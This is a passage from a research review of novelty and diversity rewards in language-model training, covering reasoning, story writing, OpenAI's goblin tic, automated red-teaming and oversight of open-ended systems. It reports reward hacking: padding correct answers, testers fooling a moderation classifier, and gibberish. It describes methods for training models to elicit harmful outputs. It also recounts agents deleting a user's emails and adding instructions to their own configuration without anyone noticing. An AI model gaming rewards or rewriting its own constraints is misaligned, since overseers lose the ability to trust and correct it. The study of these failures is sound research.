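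On another task, MERCI recovered only a little of the diversity lost in training. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write database queries and tested it on Spider, a collection of databases it had not trained on. The original model solved 94.6% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. GRPO reduced this to 82.9%, and adding MERCI brought it back to 85.6%. The accuracy of the model's most likely answer still improved, from 69.0% before training to 74.7% with GRPO alone and 78.0% with MERCI added.

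### Novelty in the model's own representations

Poor embeddings may have been the reason that Dai and colleagues' counts failed. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, used the language model's *hidden states* instead, the lists of numbers that it computes internally just before choosing each token. They averaged these over an answer to get a single list h. The bonus for an answer is then

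u = hᵀΣ⁻¹h, with Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

where the sum in the definition of Σ runs over all answers in the group and λ is a small constant. Σ records which directions the answers already cover. The bonus is low when several answers point in the same direction as h and high when h points somewhere new. With λ = 1 and lists of length 1, two answers with a similarity of 0.95 each earn 0.35, and two with a similarity of 0.2 each earn 0.49.

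The calculation is closely related to DQO's. If both methods used the same lists of length 1, and λ were 1, an answer's credit in DQO would be −log(1 − u), so both methods would rank the answers in a group in the same order. In practice, they differ mainly in where the lists come from and in the quality reward.

Tuyls and colleagues add the bonus to an outcome reward, the combination that led to padding in DQO. Padding could also raise this bonus, because irrelevant text after a correct solution would change the average of the hidden states. A model may not learn to do this in a given run, but the outcome reward would not discourage it.

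The researchers first tested the bonus without any training, by sampling many answers to each problem and using the bonus to choose a small, varied set to check. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this made checking over 50% more efficient than picking answers at random on four tests of maths, puzzles and programming. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens was more than twice as sample-efficient as using only the hidden state near the end of the answer. This method still has to generate all the answers first, so it reduces the total work only when checking an answer takes a lot of work.

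The representation-based bonus also helped in training. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a GRPO-trained model did in 256. Given many attempts, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved fewer problems than the original model, and the bonus prevented this loss. The bonus beat a method that rewards unlikely answers only when the model had many attempts. On the AIME, it was slightly worse until about 64 attempts and better after that.

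Some methods give the novelty bonus only to correct answers. One is *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which keeps a memory of embeddings of earlier answers to each problem. The bonus for a correct answer is 1 minus its similarity to the closest answer in memory or in its own group. If the closest match has a similarity of 0.9, the bonus is 0.1 before weighting. Because the memory persists, a solution method that was new early in training brings only a small bonus once the model has used it.

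Hu and colleagues add the bonus after GRPO calculates the advantages. When all the answers are correct, every advantage starts at zero and the bonus can only raise it. Common solutions therefore don't get the negative advantage that DARLING gives them, though the least novel ones get only a small bonus.

In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this bonus alone raised average single-answer accuracy on six maths tests from 47.1% to 51.1%, and pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. The full method, which also restarts failed problems from promising partial solutions, reached 52.0% and 73.2%. Requiring a correct answer prevents the model from earning novelty rewards for original mistakes. It doesn't rule out padding, because a correct solution followed by an unrelated story still has the correct answer.

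## Rewards for creative and playful writing

A story has no final answer to check, so training for creative writing relies on judgements about which text is better. Several methods use those judgements to decide which unusual texts to reward. These methods have made stories more varied but modestly reduced their quality. Story training has also produced garbled words and repeated phrases. At OpenAI, a reward for playful writing led several models to mention goblins far too often.

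### Learning from better and worse texts

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts for the same prompt, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l. It needs no separate reward during training, because the policy's own probabilities imply one. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β gives the reward as R(y) = β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, which is the same for both texts and cancels when DPO compares them. The loss for one pair is

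ℓ = −log σ(β·log(π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)) − β·log(π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in reward into the probability that a reader prefers y_w. Before training, both ratios are 1 and that probability is 50%. At β = 0.1, getting it to 73% means multiplying the odds of the preferred text over the rejected one by about 22,000. If the preferred text is always the highest-scoring one, the same few kinds of text gain from these large shifts every time.

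### Choosing unusual winners

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep this loss and change the pairs. Their method, DivPO, builds each pair in three steps:

1. The model writes many texts for a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Texts in the top ρ percent of the score range form a good group, and texts in the bottom ρ percent form a bad group.
3. The most unusual text in the good group becomes the preferred one, and the most typical text in the bad group becomes the rejected one.

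Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and ρ is 30%. The preferred text in ordinary DPO would be the one that scored 1, but in DivPO it might be one that scored 0.72, if that was the most unusual text above the quality threshold of 0.7. "Unusual" can mean that the model was unlikely to write the text, that its words are rare in the group, or that another language model picked it as the odd one out.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 10,000 fictional people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. More than 10% of them were named Astrid. On average across the three attributes, the number of distinct values was 24% of the number of valid answers. DPO on fresh samples lowered this to 9%, while DivPO raised it to 54% with almost no change in the reward model's score. A quality gate was easy to apply in this task because any answer in the right format counted as good.

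For stories, the researchers first asked the models for five words that might appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower on quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. DivPO's lists contained 58 different words, none of them more than five times, and had the same average quality score as DPO's.

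An untrained copy of Llama then wrote a one-paragraph story from each list.

| Source of the five words | Distinct words in the stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

Quality falls as the threshold loosens. At 50%, every text belongs to one group or the other, so the preferred text may be only just above the middle of the score range. Even then, the stories had 30% more distinct words than DPO's and a quality score about 7% lower. But the untrained model wrote the stories, so the experiment shows that varied keywords lead to varied stories, not that DivPO can teach a model to write them.

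### Giving unusual winners more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, worked with stories that people had written. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, many users answer the same prompt and readers vote on the results, which gives both variety and a rough measure of quality. The researchers computed each story's *deviation* δ, its average distance from the other stories for that prompt, and multiplied the DPO loss by the deviation of the preferred story:

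diversified DPO loss = δ·ℓ

A winning story with a deviation of 0.6 therefore counts twice as much as one with 0.3. The weight changes how much the model learns from a pair but not which story won, so a losing story isn't rewarded for being strange. Because people wrote all the stories, the model sees little gibberish it could learn to imitate.

The best model Chung and colleagues trained, which has 8 billion parameters, produced writing about as diverse as the human-written dataset and similar in quality to that of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the best models they examined. A comparison by human judges also supported the claim that the method adds variety while maintaining quality.

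Quality dropped when there were too few stories per prompt. With only two, both have the same deviation, so the two get the same weight. Small changes to the objective, or training on better stories, fixed this. The researchers had also tried ordinary reinforcement learning in pilot runs, but it didn't work. They note that a robust reward model for creative writing is hard to build because readers disagree.

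Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, replace the single weight with a sum of four scores for the preferred text:

creative loss = (λ_d·δ + λ_n·ν + λ_s·ξ + λ_q·γ)·ℓ

The λs set how much each score matters. The scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are:

- **Diversity, δ**, the average distance from the other preferred texts for the prompt.
- **Novelty, ν**, which starts from the average distance in meaning between the words of a text. It is the absolute difference between that average and the same figure for the other preferred texts.
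- **Surprise, ξ**, which is 2^(−log P(y)), where P(y) is the probability that a separate language model gives to the text.
- **Quality, γ**, the score from a reward model.

Because the novelty score uses an absolute difference, a text whose words are unusually close in meaning also counts as novel. A monotonous text can therefore receive extra weight if it is the preferred text in its pair.

The training pairs came from a collection of more than 200,000 human answers to over 30 creativity tests, such as thinking of new uses for an object, with each answer rated by at least two people. Models trained with a given score generally did best on that score, which is unsurprising because training and testing used the same formulas. Adding the quality term raised quality and lowered the other scores.

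Human judges provide a more independent check. In 320 comparisons of sentence completions, they found the model trained for diversity, novelty and surprise more creative than all four baselines, including GPT-4o. The model also trained for quality did slightly less well. But with five trained models and four baselines, each pairing of a model with a baseline had only about 16 comparisons, and the judges rated creativity, not quality. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed more unsafe or toxic answers, even to harmless prompts, possibly in part because their dataset includes tests of malevolent creativity.

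### Scoring value and originality

The *context-based score* of Franceschelli and Musolesi, the reward behind the noisy poems described earlier, can be used with reinforcement learning or with DPO. For a request x and a text y, it is

s = λ_v·log p(x|y) − λ_o·log p(y|x)

where p comes from the original model. The first term is the quality term, which they call value. To compute it, the researchers add a question such as "How would you describe this text?" after the poem and check how probable the original request is as the answer. The second term is surprisal, which they call originality.

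Both weights were set to 1 for the poems. With exact probabilities, this would have removed any reward for fitting the request. By Bayes' rule, log p(x|y) − log p(y|x) equals log p(x) − log p(y), where x is the request and y is the poem. Since the request is fixed, the score would have depended only on how rare the poem was overall.

The score used in training avoids this cancellation because it averages each term over its own tokens. If the request has 15 tokens and the poem has 150, a given change in log-probability counts ten times as much in the value term. The balance between the terms therefore depends partly on length, and rescaling the terms, as two of the versions did, can easily upset it.

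For the DPO version, the researchers ranked candidate poems once by value and once by originality, then added the two ranks. They used the poem with the best total as the preferred text and the one with the worst as the rejected text. With this method, 96% of poems for familiar kinds of request and 92% for new kinds were free of noisy text, far more than with the rescaled scores.

However, the reward did not stop the model from copying. On new kinds of request, the longest passage that matched an existing poem grew from 8 tokens before training to 40 with DPO and 41 with the plain sum, though each of these maximums could come from a single poem. A copied text can still be an improbable response to a request, since surprisal under the original model doesn't measure overlap with published poems. On two sets of maths problems, every version stayed within about a point of the original model's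 accuracy.

### Garbled words, repetition and familiar plots

*Training Emergent Joint Associations* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) rewarded models for connecting ideas that rarely appear together. Story scores rose by 9.8% to 13.4% in three models, but one model's score on programming tasks fell by 1.5%. The paper also reports that answers occasionally became less fluent or less grounded in fact, mainly when they involved code. Language models both provided the reward and judged the stories, so some of the improvement may reflect preferences they share.

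Training a model to write stories can damage its language even when the reward doesn't favour novelty. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction while a language model scored each story against a fixed list of criteria. The training reward kept rising, but the stories' win rate against those of the original model levelled off at about 55% to 65%. Entropy fell steadily, a score for repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58, and non-English tokens appeared in the middle of some stories. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* lists similar faults, including garbled fragments, dialogue that only sounds profound, and needless epilogues.

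Motwani and colleagues reduced the repetition by changing the reward during training. They introduced 13 criteria, one every 100 steps, and always gave the newest criterion half of the total weight. A frozen copy of the model compared stories in pairs instead of giving each one a score. Repetition fell to 7.52, below the original model's level, and entropy stayed nearly constant. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

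The researchers then added the bonus that Tuyls and colleagues had designed for reasoning, which rewards answers with unusual hidden states. The win rate against the original model dropped from 73.9% to 60.0% on one story benchmark and from 69.3% to 48.9% on another, while the score on a third rose from 80.9 to 82.2. The second drop could be mostly chance, since just shuffling the order of the criteria gave win rates from 51.4% to 72.1% on that benchmark. On the first benchmark, the shuffled runs never fell below 73.9%, so the bonus probably made those stories worse.

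A model can also vary its wording while its plots stay the same. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories became less varied even under training methods designed to preserve diversity. Its preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the data. Most of these methods reward distance between embeddings, which can easily miss such a pattern.

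Better reward models would help, but they are hard to train. The one in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which generates reasons for preferring one story to another, matches human preferences 68% of the time.

### Creative answers that become routine

In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding creative answers is partly self-defeating, because training makes a successful answer more likely to recur, and an answer that recurs is no longer novel. They call this the *creative paradox*. They also distinguish diversity, the spread among a model's answers, from deviation, the distance from a reference model's usual answers.

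Their alternative leaves the model that writes the answers unchanged. Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write a *primer*, a short piece of guidance for each prompt, which the first model reads before it answers. The reward multiplies scores for the quality and variety of the resulting answers, so it reinforces useful guidance instead of any particular answer. Of the primed model's 64 answers per prompt, an average of 22.8 were novel, good and distinct in meaning. Two methods that trained the answering model directly averaged 16.4 and 7.6. One was DARLING, and the other was a reinforcement learning version of Chung and colleagues' method.

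Training the direct method on more samples did not close the gap and sometimes made the results worse. This fits the paradox but doesn't establish it, because rewards for group diversity already give a lower score to an answer as it becomes common. The primer's reward can also include distance from the reference model's answers, which the rewards for the two direct methods don't include.

*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses fine-tuning instead of a novelty bonus. It trains a model to insert markers that switch it into a looser style, closer to that of a model before post-training. Human annotators rated the resulting model's stories more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3% of cases.

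### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest case of a lively phrase becoming routine. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors more and more often. A reward for a playful style caused this new sameness. The reward favoured writing that sounded less solemn, but it was not a novelty bonus, because it didn't measure how improbable an answer was or how far it differed from others.

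In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 came out, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this especially alarming, because a single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless.

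Mentions of "goblin" jumped again with GPT-5.4, and this time they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so on average its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

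The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher. That figure doesn't show how much higher, but a small advantage can produce a strong habit if reinforcement learning rewards it thousands of times.

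OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Even so, as creature words became more common in Nerdy samples during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other. The evidence is a parallel rise, not an experiment that removed the reward and left everything else alone, but OpenAI also describes a way for the habit to spread further:

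1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which happen to contain creature words.
2. The model uses those words more often in the samples it writes during training.
3. Developers reuse some of these samples as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitation.
4. A model trained on those examples produces the words even more readily.

Once the samples are reused in training, the creature words become part of the data distribution, and a later model can learn them through ordinary imitation, without the reward. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

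A reward that scores each answer separately gives the same credit for mentioning a goblin no matter how many earlier answers mentioned one. Rewarding diversity across a group of answers might not have prevented the habit of mentioning goblins either, because answers that differ in substance can all mention one.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of creatures such as goblins and gremlins dropped. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creature words and filtered out training examples containing them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions and published a command that removes the instruction.

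## Evidence on harmful outputs

Three separate claims link novelty training to harmful outputs such as abuse, dangerous instructions and confident falsehoods. The first is that a developer can deliberately use a novelty bonus to produce harmful outputs. The second is that a bonus meant for something else can accidentally make them more common. The third is that a system that keeps producing new things becomes harder to check in advance. Experiments have settled the first claim, but few have measured accidental harm, and the third claim still rests mostly on argument.

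### Paying a model to find harm

Developers test language models by trying to make them misbehave, which they call *red teaming*. Human testers are slow and expensive, so researchers also train a second language model to write the test inputs. The target model answers each input, and a classifier scores how harmful the answer is, which gives the second model its quality reward. When trained on this reward alone, the second model finds a few inputs that draw harmful answers and repeats them, so the developer keeps finding the same weaknesses.

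Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added an entropy bonus and two novelty terms. If x is a test input and y is the target's answer, the tester π maximises

E[R(y) − λ₀·log π(x) + λ₁·B₁(x) + λ₂·B₂(x)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where R is the harm score, the λs are weights and the term in log π(x) is the entropy bonus. B₁ falls as x shares more word sequences with the inputs the tester has already written. B₂ falls as the embedding of x gets closer to theirs. Both compare x with everything the tester has written during training, so an input loses value once the tester has used it. The novelty terms don't refer to harm at all, and would work the same way if R scored politeness.

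Rewarding unfamiliar text can also reward gibberish. For targets that follow instructions, Hong and colleagues wanted inputs that a real user might type, so they used a gibberish detector to estimate the probability that each input was nonsense and subtracted it from the tester's reward. The tester easily learned to avoid this penalty. Results were similar when the entropy bonus had a weight below 1, but at a weight of 1 the share of inputs that drew a toxic answer dropped considerably.

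When the training objective included all the terms, the tester's inputs varied much more in wording and meaning than those of earlier methods. They elicited harmful outputs about as often as the earlier methods' inputs when the target model was continuing a text, and more often when it was following instructions. The entropy bonus alone made the inputs slightly more varied in meaning but not in wording.

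Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, ran into the padding that also appeared in maths training. Their tester could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised length. Their reward multiplies four scores:

- whether the target misbehaved;
- how closely the tester's first attempt resembles an example written for the assigned goal;
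- how much each later attempt differs from the most similar earlier one;
- length, on a scale from 0.5 to 1, so that a long input loses at most half its reward.

Multiplying the scores discourages the tester from neglecting any one of them. In one version, the researchers also removed the part of each embedding that reflected the topic, so the tester had to vary its style. They compared these methods on a safety-trained model and used a moderation tool to measure success.

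| Tester | Variety | Variety of style | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained on success alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity bonus | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Assigned goals, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Assigned goals, repeated attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Repeated attempts, paid for style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Rewarding difference from earlier attempts produced seven times as much variety as training on success alone, but lowered success by ten points. Results from Hong and colleagues' curiosity bonus varied enormously across three runs, and its inputs looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their higher variety score.

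The success rates overstate how well every method worked. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the target had done the specific thing assigned, success fell to 15% for the single-attempt tester and 3% for the repeated-attempt ones. The testers had mostly learned to trigger the moderation tool. Hong and colleagues' best-known result has a similar problem. They found 196 inputs that drew supposedly toxic answers from a Llama 2 chat model, which had scored 0% in its developer's own toxicity test. One of those answers politely explained that college football is not a real activity, and the classifier gave it a 51% chance of being toxic. Rewarding a tester for novelty leads it to search for inputs the grader misjudges as much as for inputs that make the target fail.

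### How rare answers surface

Safety training can make harmful answers rare without eliminating them. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in N independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 100 samples, that chance is 9.5% when p = 0.1% and 63% when p = 1%.

A modest flattening of the output distribution can make a rare harmful answer ten times as likely. Suppose the reference model refuses a request with one stock reply 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives one particular harmful answer. A surprisal bonus with a third of the KL penalty's weight raises both probabilities to the power 2/3, which increases the harmful answer's share from 0.1% to 1%. If the original 0.1% is spread evenly over a thousand different harmful answers, their combined share increases to about 9%.

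A quality reward can cancel this. With a KL weight of 0.1, scoring the single harmful answer 0.23 below the refusal brings that answer's probability back to 0.1%. But a developer who trains a model to write varied stories may not include any harmful requests, and then the reward never penalizes a harmful answer relative to a refusal. Only an experiment can show whether flattening learned on stories carries over to harmful requests.

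The chance of a harmful output also rises with the number of prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance of at least one harmful output across n different prompts as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability for prompt i. If every pᵢ were 1 in 100,000, a test with 1,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of producing a harmful output, while a million prompts from users would almost certainly produce one. In practice, much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, which a small test can easily miss.

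Sampling experiments are consistent with the arithmetic. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, found that drawing more samples from a safety-trained model, or sampling more randomly, steadily raised the chance of at least one unsafe answer. They did not change the model's weights, so the result shows that unsafe answers remain available but does not show that diversity training would make them more likely.

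More varied outputs could also make harm worse without making it more frequent. *XTC* (2026), which describes a sampling method that excludes the most likely tokens, warns that such methods can make spam, deception and disinformation less repetitive. It recommends testing the methods on harmful prompts as well as benign ones.

### Safety tests of diversity-trained models

Few researchers have run that kind of test on models trained for diversity. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) ran the most direct one in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned several models on about 52,000 instructions with replies, using either the ordinary loss or one designed to preserve variety. Their own loss, TOFU, gives more weight to tokens the model predicts poorly and keeps the model from becoming too confident.

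Two of the models, Qwen-3-8B and Phi-4-14B, already tended to refuse harmful requests. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, TOFU cut the overlap between Qwen's answers to harmless short prompts from 44.9 to 24.1 on a 100-point scale, and between Phi's from 46.6 to 21.8. Quality fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. On harmful requests from two standard test sets, TOFU did not increase how often these two safety-trained models failed to refuse. The other models already complied so often that they had little room to get worse.

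This is reassuring about TOFU but is weaker evidence about novelty bonuses, because TOFU learns from existing replies and never rewards a model for an unusual answer of its own. The test was also too small to detect changes in rare behaviour. With ten answers to each of 100 requests, a rise in the rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.2% would add about one harmful answer. Detecting that rise with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take more than 20,000 independent answers from each model.

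Any such test also needs a control group, because fine-tuning can weaken safety by itself. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that after training on ordinary instructions, a Mistral model's non-refusing answers became more toxic on average, and the worst ones became more toxic still. A Llama model complied with more harmful requests as training went on, but the toxicity of its answers changed much less. Without a control, harm that any fine-tuning might have caused could be attributed to the diversity bonus. Counting refusals alone could also miss changes in the answers the model does give.

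Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed a rise in toxic answers, but this is also not clear evidence against novelty rewards, because their training data included malevolent examples.

### Originality and false statements

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the same mechanism produces original text and plausible falsehoods. To write something new, a model must give some probability to text beyond its training data, and some of that text will be false. This seems right, but it doesn't show how many falsehoods come with a given amount of originality.

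*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) suggests that the trade-off between creativity and accuracy isn't fixed. Some of the methods it tested for reducing false statements increased divergent creativity, the ability to come up with varied and unusual answers, while others decreased it. Convergent creativity, the ability to find answers that work, hardly changed. The researchers had expected the methods to suppress creativity. The experiment reduced falsehoods and measured creativity, so its results might not predict how a novelty bonus affects falsehoods.

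Klypa and Cherednichenko also tested factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions. TOFU's accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. A loss from Verine and colleagues, which produced the most varied text, lowered accuracy and writing quality. But these tests used only the model's most likely answer, so they would miss falsehoods in less likely answers. A model's output can also include invented facts that support an unusual choice. For example, the output of Li and colleagues' diversity-trained model included a false claim that it had used a secure random number generator.

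### Unpredictable by construction

The argument about foresight concerns *open-ended* systems, which are meant to go on producing new things indefinitely. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term from the viewpoint of an observer who tries to predict the system's outputs. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error about the output at time T after studying everything up to time t. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

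- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, some still later T′ has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** studying for longer helps, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Static on a television fails the novelty condition once the observer has learned its statistics. If the television keeps switching to arbitrary channels, the observer can't use past channels to predict the next one, so the learnability condition isn't met.

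Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this definition to argue that safety must come before deployment. An observer who stops studying the system will always meet later outputs that are harder to predict, so a safety check made at launch may not hold for outputs a year later. Continued study doesn't guarantee that an overseer keeps up, either. Suppose someone who stopped studying in January has an expected error of 2 for March's output and 5 for June's, while someone who studied through May has an expected error of 3 for June's. The extra study helped, but June's output is still harder for the second person to predict than March's was for the first.

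The weak step in the argument is inferring that hard-to-predict outputs are harmful. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended because its successive strategies surprised experts, who could still learn from them. Its moves were unpredictable, but it could only place stones on a board. The argument is stronger for agents that can send messages, run code or change their own instructions, because an unforeseen output from them can do damage before anyone has studied it.

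Sheth and colleagues describe some early cases involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that works in users' real accounts. One agent began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. Another set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration, and no one noticed the change for two weeks. These incidents show that a long-running agent can drift from its constraints. However, losing an instruction is a fairly ordinary failure, and the incidents are not evidence about novelty bonuses.

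The paper also claims that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. It gives reasons to expect trade-offs but no proof that they are unavoidable. A better safety check could presumably improve safety without reducing speed or novelty.

Hughes and colleagues accept that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design". They argue that superhuman AI needs open-endedness anyway, because a fixed collection of human data can't supply knowledge nobody has discovered yet. The system has to propose ideas, test them and build on the results. They also think people can guide it by choosing which discoveries to pursue, and that language models could help steer the search because they have learned a good deal about what humans find interesting.

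Hughes and colleagues also argue from their definition that a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from its outputs, so keeping it understandable is part of making it useful. This gives developers a reason to want oversight but not a method of providing it, and Hughes and colleagues concede that directing such a system while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem.

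The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Hughes and colleagues want safety research to proceed alongside open-endedness research, and Sheth and colleagues say they don't want to restrict development broadly. They also accept that open-ended search can improve safety by finding varied test cases, but say the same search can produce failures nobody tested for. The two sides still disagree about how much oversight has to work before such systems leave the laboratory.

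### When sameness is the hazard

Avoiding novelty also carries risks. Rios-Sialer argues that AI safety should treat uniform output as a central problem, because a model that keeps only the most common patterns in its data erases people who don't fit them. When asked for a love story about a nurse, Claude 3.5 Haiku defaulted to a woman in a heterosexual relationship. Even when the story began with a nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes contrived the plot so that the nurse was female.

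That result comes from one model and one prompt, but it shows how an output can be fluent, inoffensive and typical and still leave people out. Rios-Sialer also worries that people who rely on such models will gradually lose alternative ways of understanding their lives, and that societies will lose knowledge. This worry rests largely on an analogy with social media, so it is more speculative than the finding of bias.

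Whether variety is good depends on what the output is for. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) distinguishes factual accuracy and safety, which call for consistent answers, from creative usefulness and fair representation, which call for varied ones. Training for one aim can damage another. For example, Dhingra cites evidence that reward models trained for safety penalise African American English, so a reward meant to prevent harm can also remove the dialect from a model's writing.

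A single answer may need both consistency and variety. Dhingra gives the example of a question about managing severe chronic pain. The reply should be consistent about drug interactions and dangerous doses but offer a range of treatments, including medicines and therapy. A novelty bonus computed on the whole answer doesn't distinguish between these parts, so it could reward a model for changing the dose.

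## How the pressure is limited and where each limit fails

No matter how novel an output is, a stranger one could usually get a bigger bonus, so every working system limits the bonus. Developers give it a small weight, cap it, multiply it by the quality reward, apply it only above a quality threshold, add a KL penalty, or subtract points for known tricks. Each of these can keep nonsense from getting the highest reward. A correct answer with irrelevant text attached is much harder to prevent, unless the quality reward covers the whole text.

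### Scoring four answers

Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem. The plain answer is the standard solution. The fresh answer uses an unusual method and explains it a little less well. The nonsense answer is gibberish, and the padded answer is a correct solution followed by an unrelated story. The table combines their quality and novelty in four ways:

- the sum, which is quality plus twice the novelty;
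- the same sum with the bonus capped at 0.5;
- the product of quality and novelty;
- the sum with a gate, so that answers with a quality below 0.5 get no bonus.

| Answer | Quality | Novelty | Sum | Capped | Product | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| Fresh | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 2.00 |
| Nonsense | 0.05 | 1.0 | 2.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
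| Padded, only the final answer checked | 1.0 | 0.95 | 2.90 | 1.50 | 0.95 | 2.90 |
| Padded, whole text judged | 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The sum ranks nonsense above the fresh answer. Any weight between 0.2 and about 1.9 would rank the fresh answer above both the plain answer and the nonsense. But the developer has to find that range, and it can change as the model learns.

With the cap, novelty can never make up for a quality gap of more than 0.5. The product needs no weight, but it penalizes good ordinary answers: the plain answer scores only 0.09, barely more than the nonsense. The gate doesn't change the plain answer's score, but it fails just above the threshold, where an answer with a quality of 0.5 and a novelty of 1 would score 2.5 and beat the fresh answer.

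When the quality reward checks only the final answer, the padded answer ranks first in every column. It scores higher than the fresh answer on both quality and novelty, so no formula that rewards both can rank it lower. If a judge reads the whole text and the padded answer's quality score falls to 0.3, the cap, the product and the gate all rank it below the fresh answer, but the sum still ranks it first.

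### Paying only correct answers

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* combines a small weight, a cap and a gate in a method called DIVER. The model writes eight answers to each maths problem. A wrong answer gets 0, and a correct one gets

1 + λ·min(d, 0.65)

where d measures how much the answer differs from the other seven. The researchers set λ to 0.1 and reduce it during training, so the bonus never exceeds 0.065. One version of d is based on overlapping word sequences. The other is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in none of the other answers.

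When the bonus went to all answers or only to wrong ones, test scores fell badly and answers grew extremely long, because longer answers scored as more diverse. A length penalty stopped the growth but didn't restore accuracy. With the bonus restricted to correct answers, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% on six maths tests, compared with 40.7% for GRPO with clip-higher. On the 2025 AIME, it solved 48.9% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 42.2%, a difference of two problems.

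Chen and colleagues didn't test DIVER's rule, because their diversity term applied to the whole group of answers, right or wrong. Their model padded its correct answers, but that doesn't directly contradict this. The version of DARLING that counted new word sequences is a closer test. It gave wrong answers no reward, and the model still padded its correct ones.

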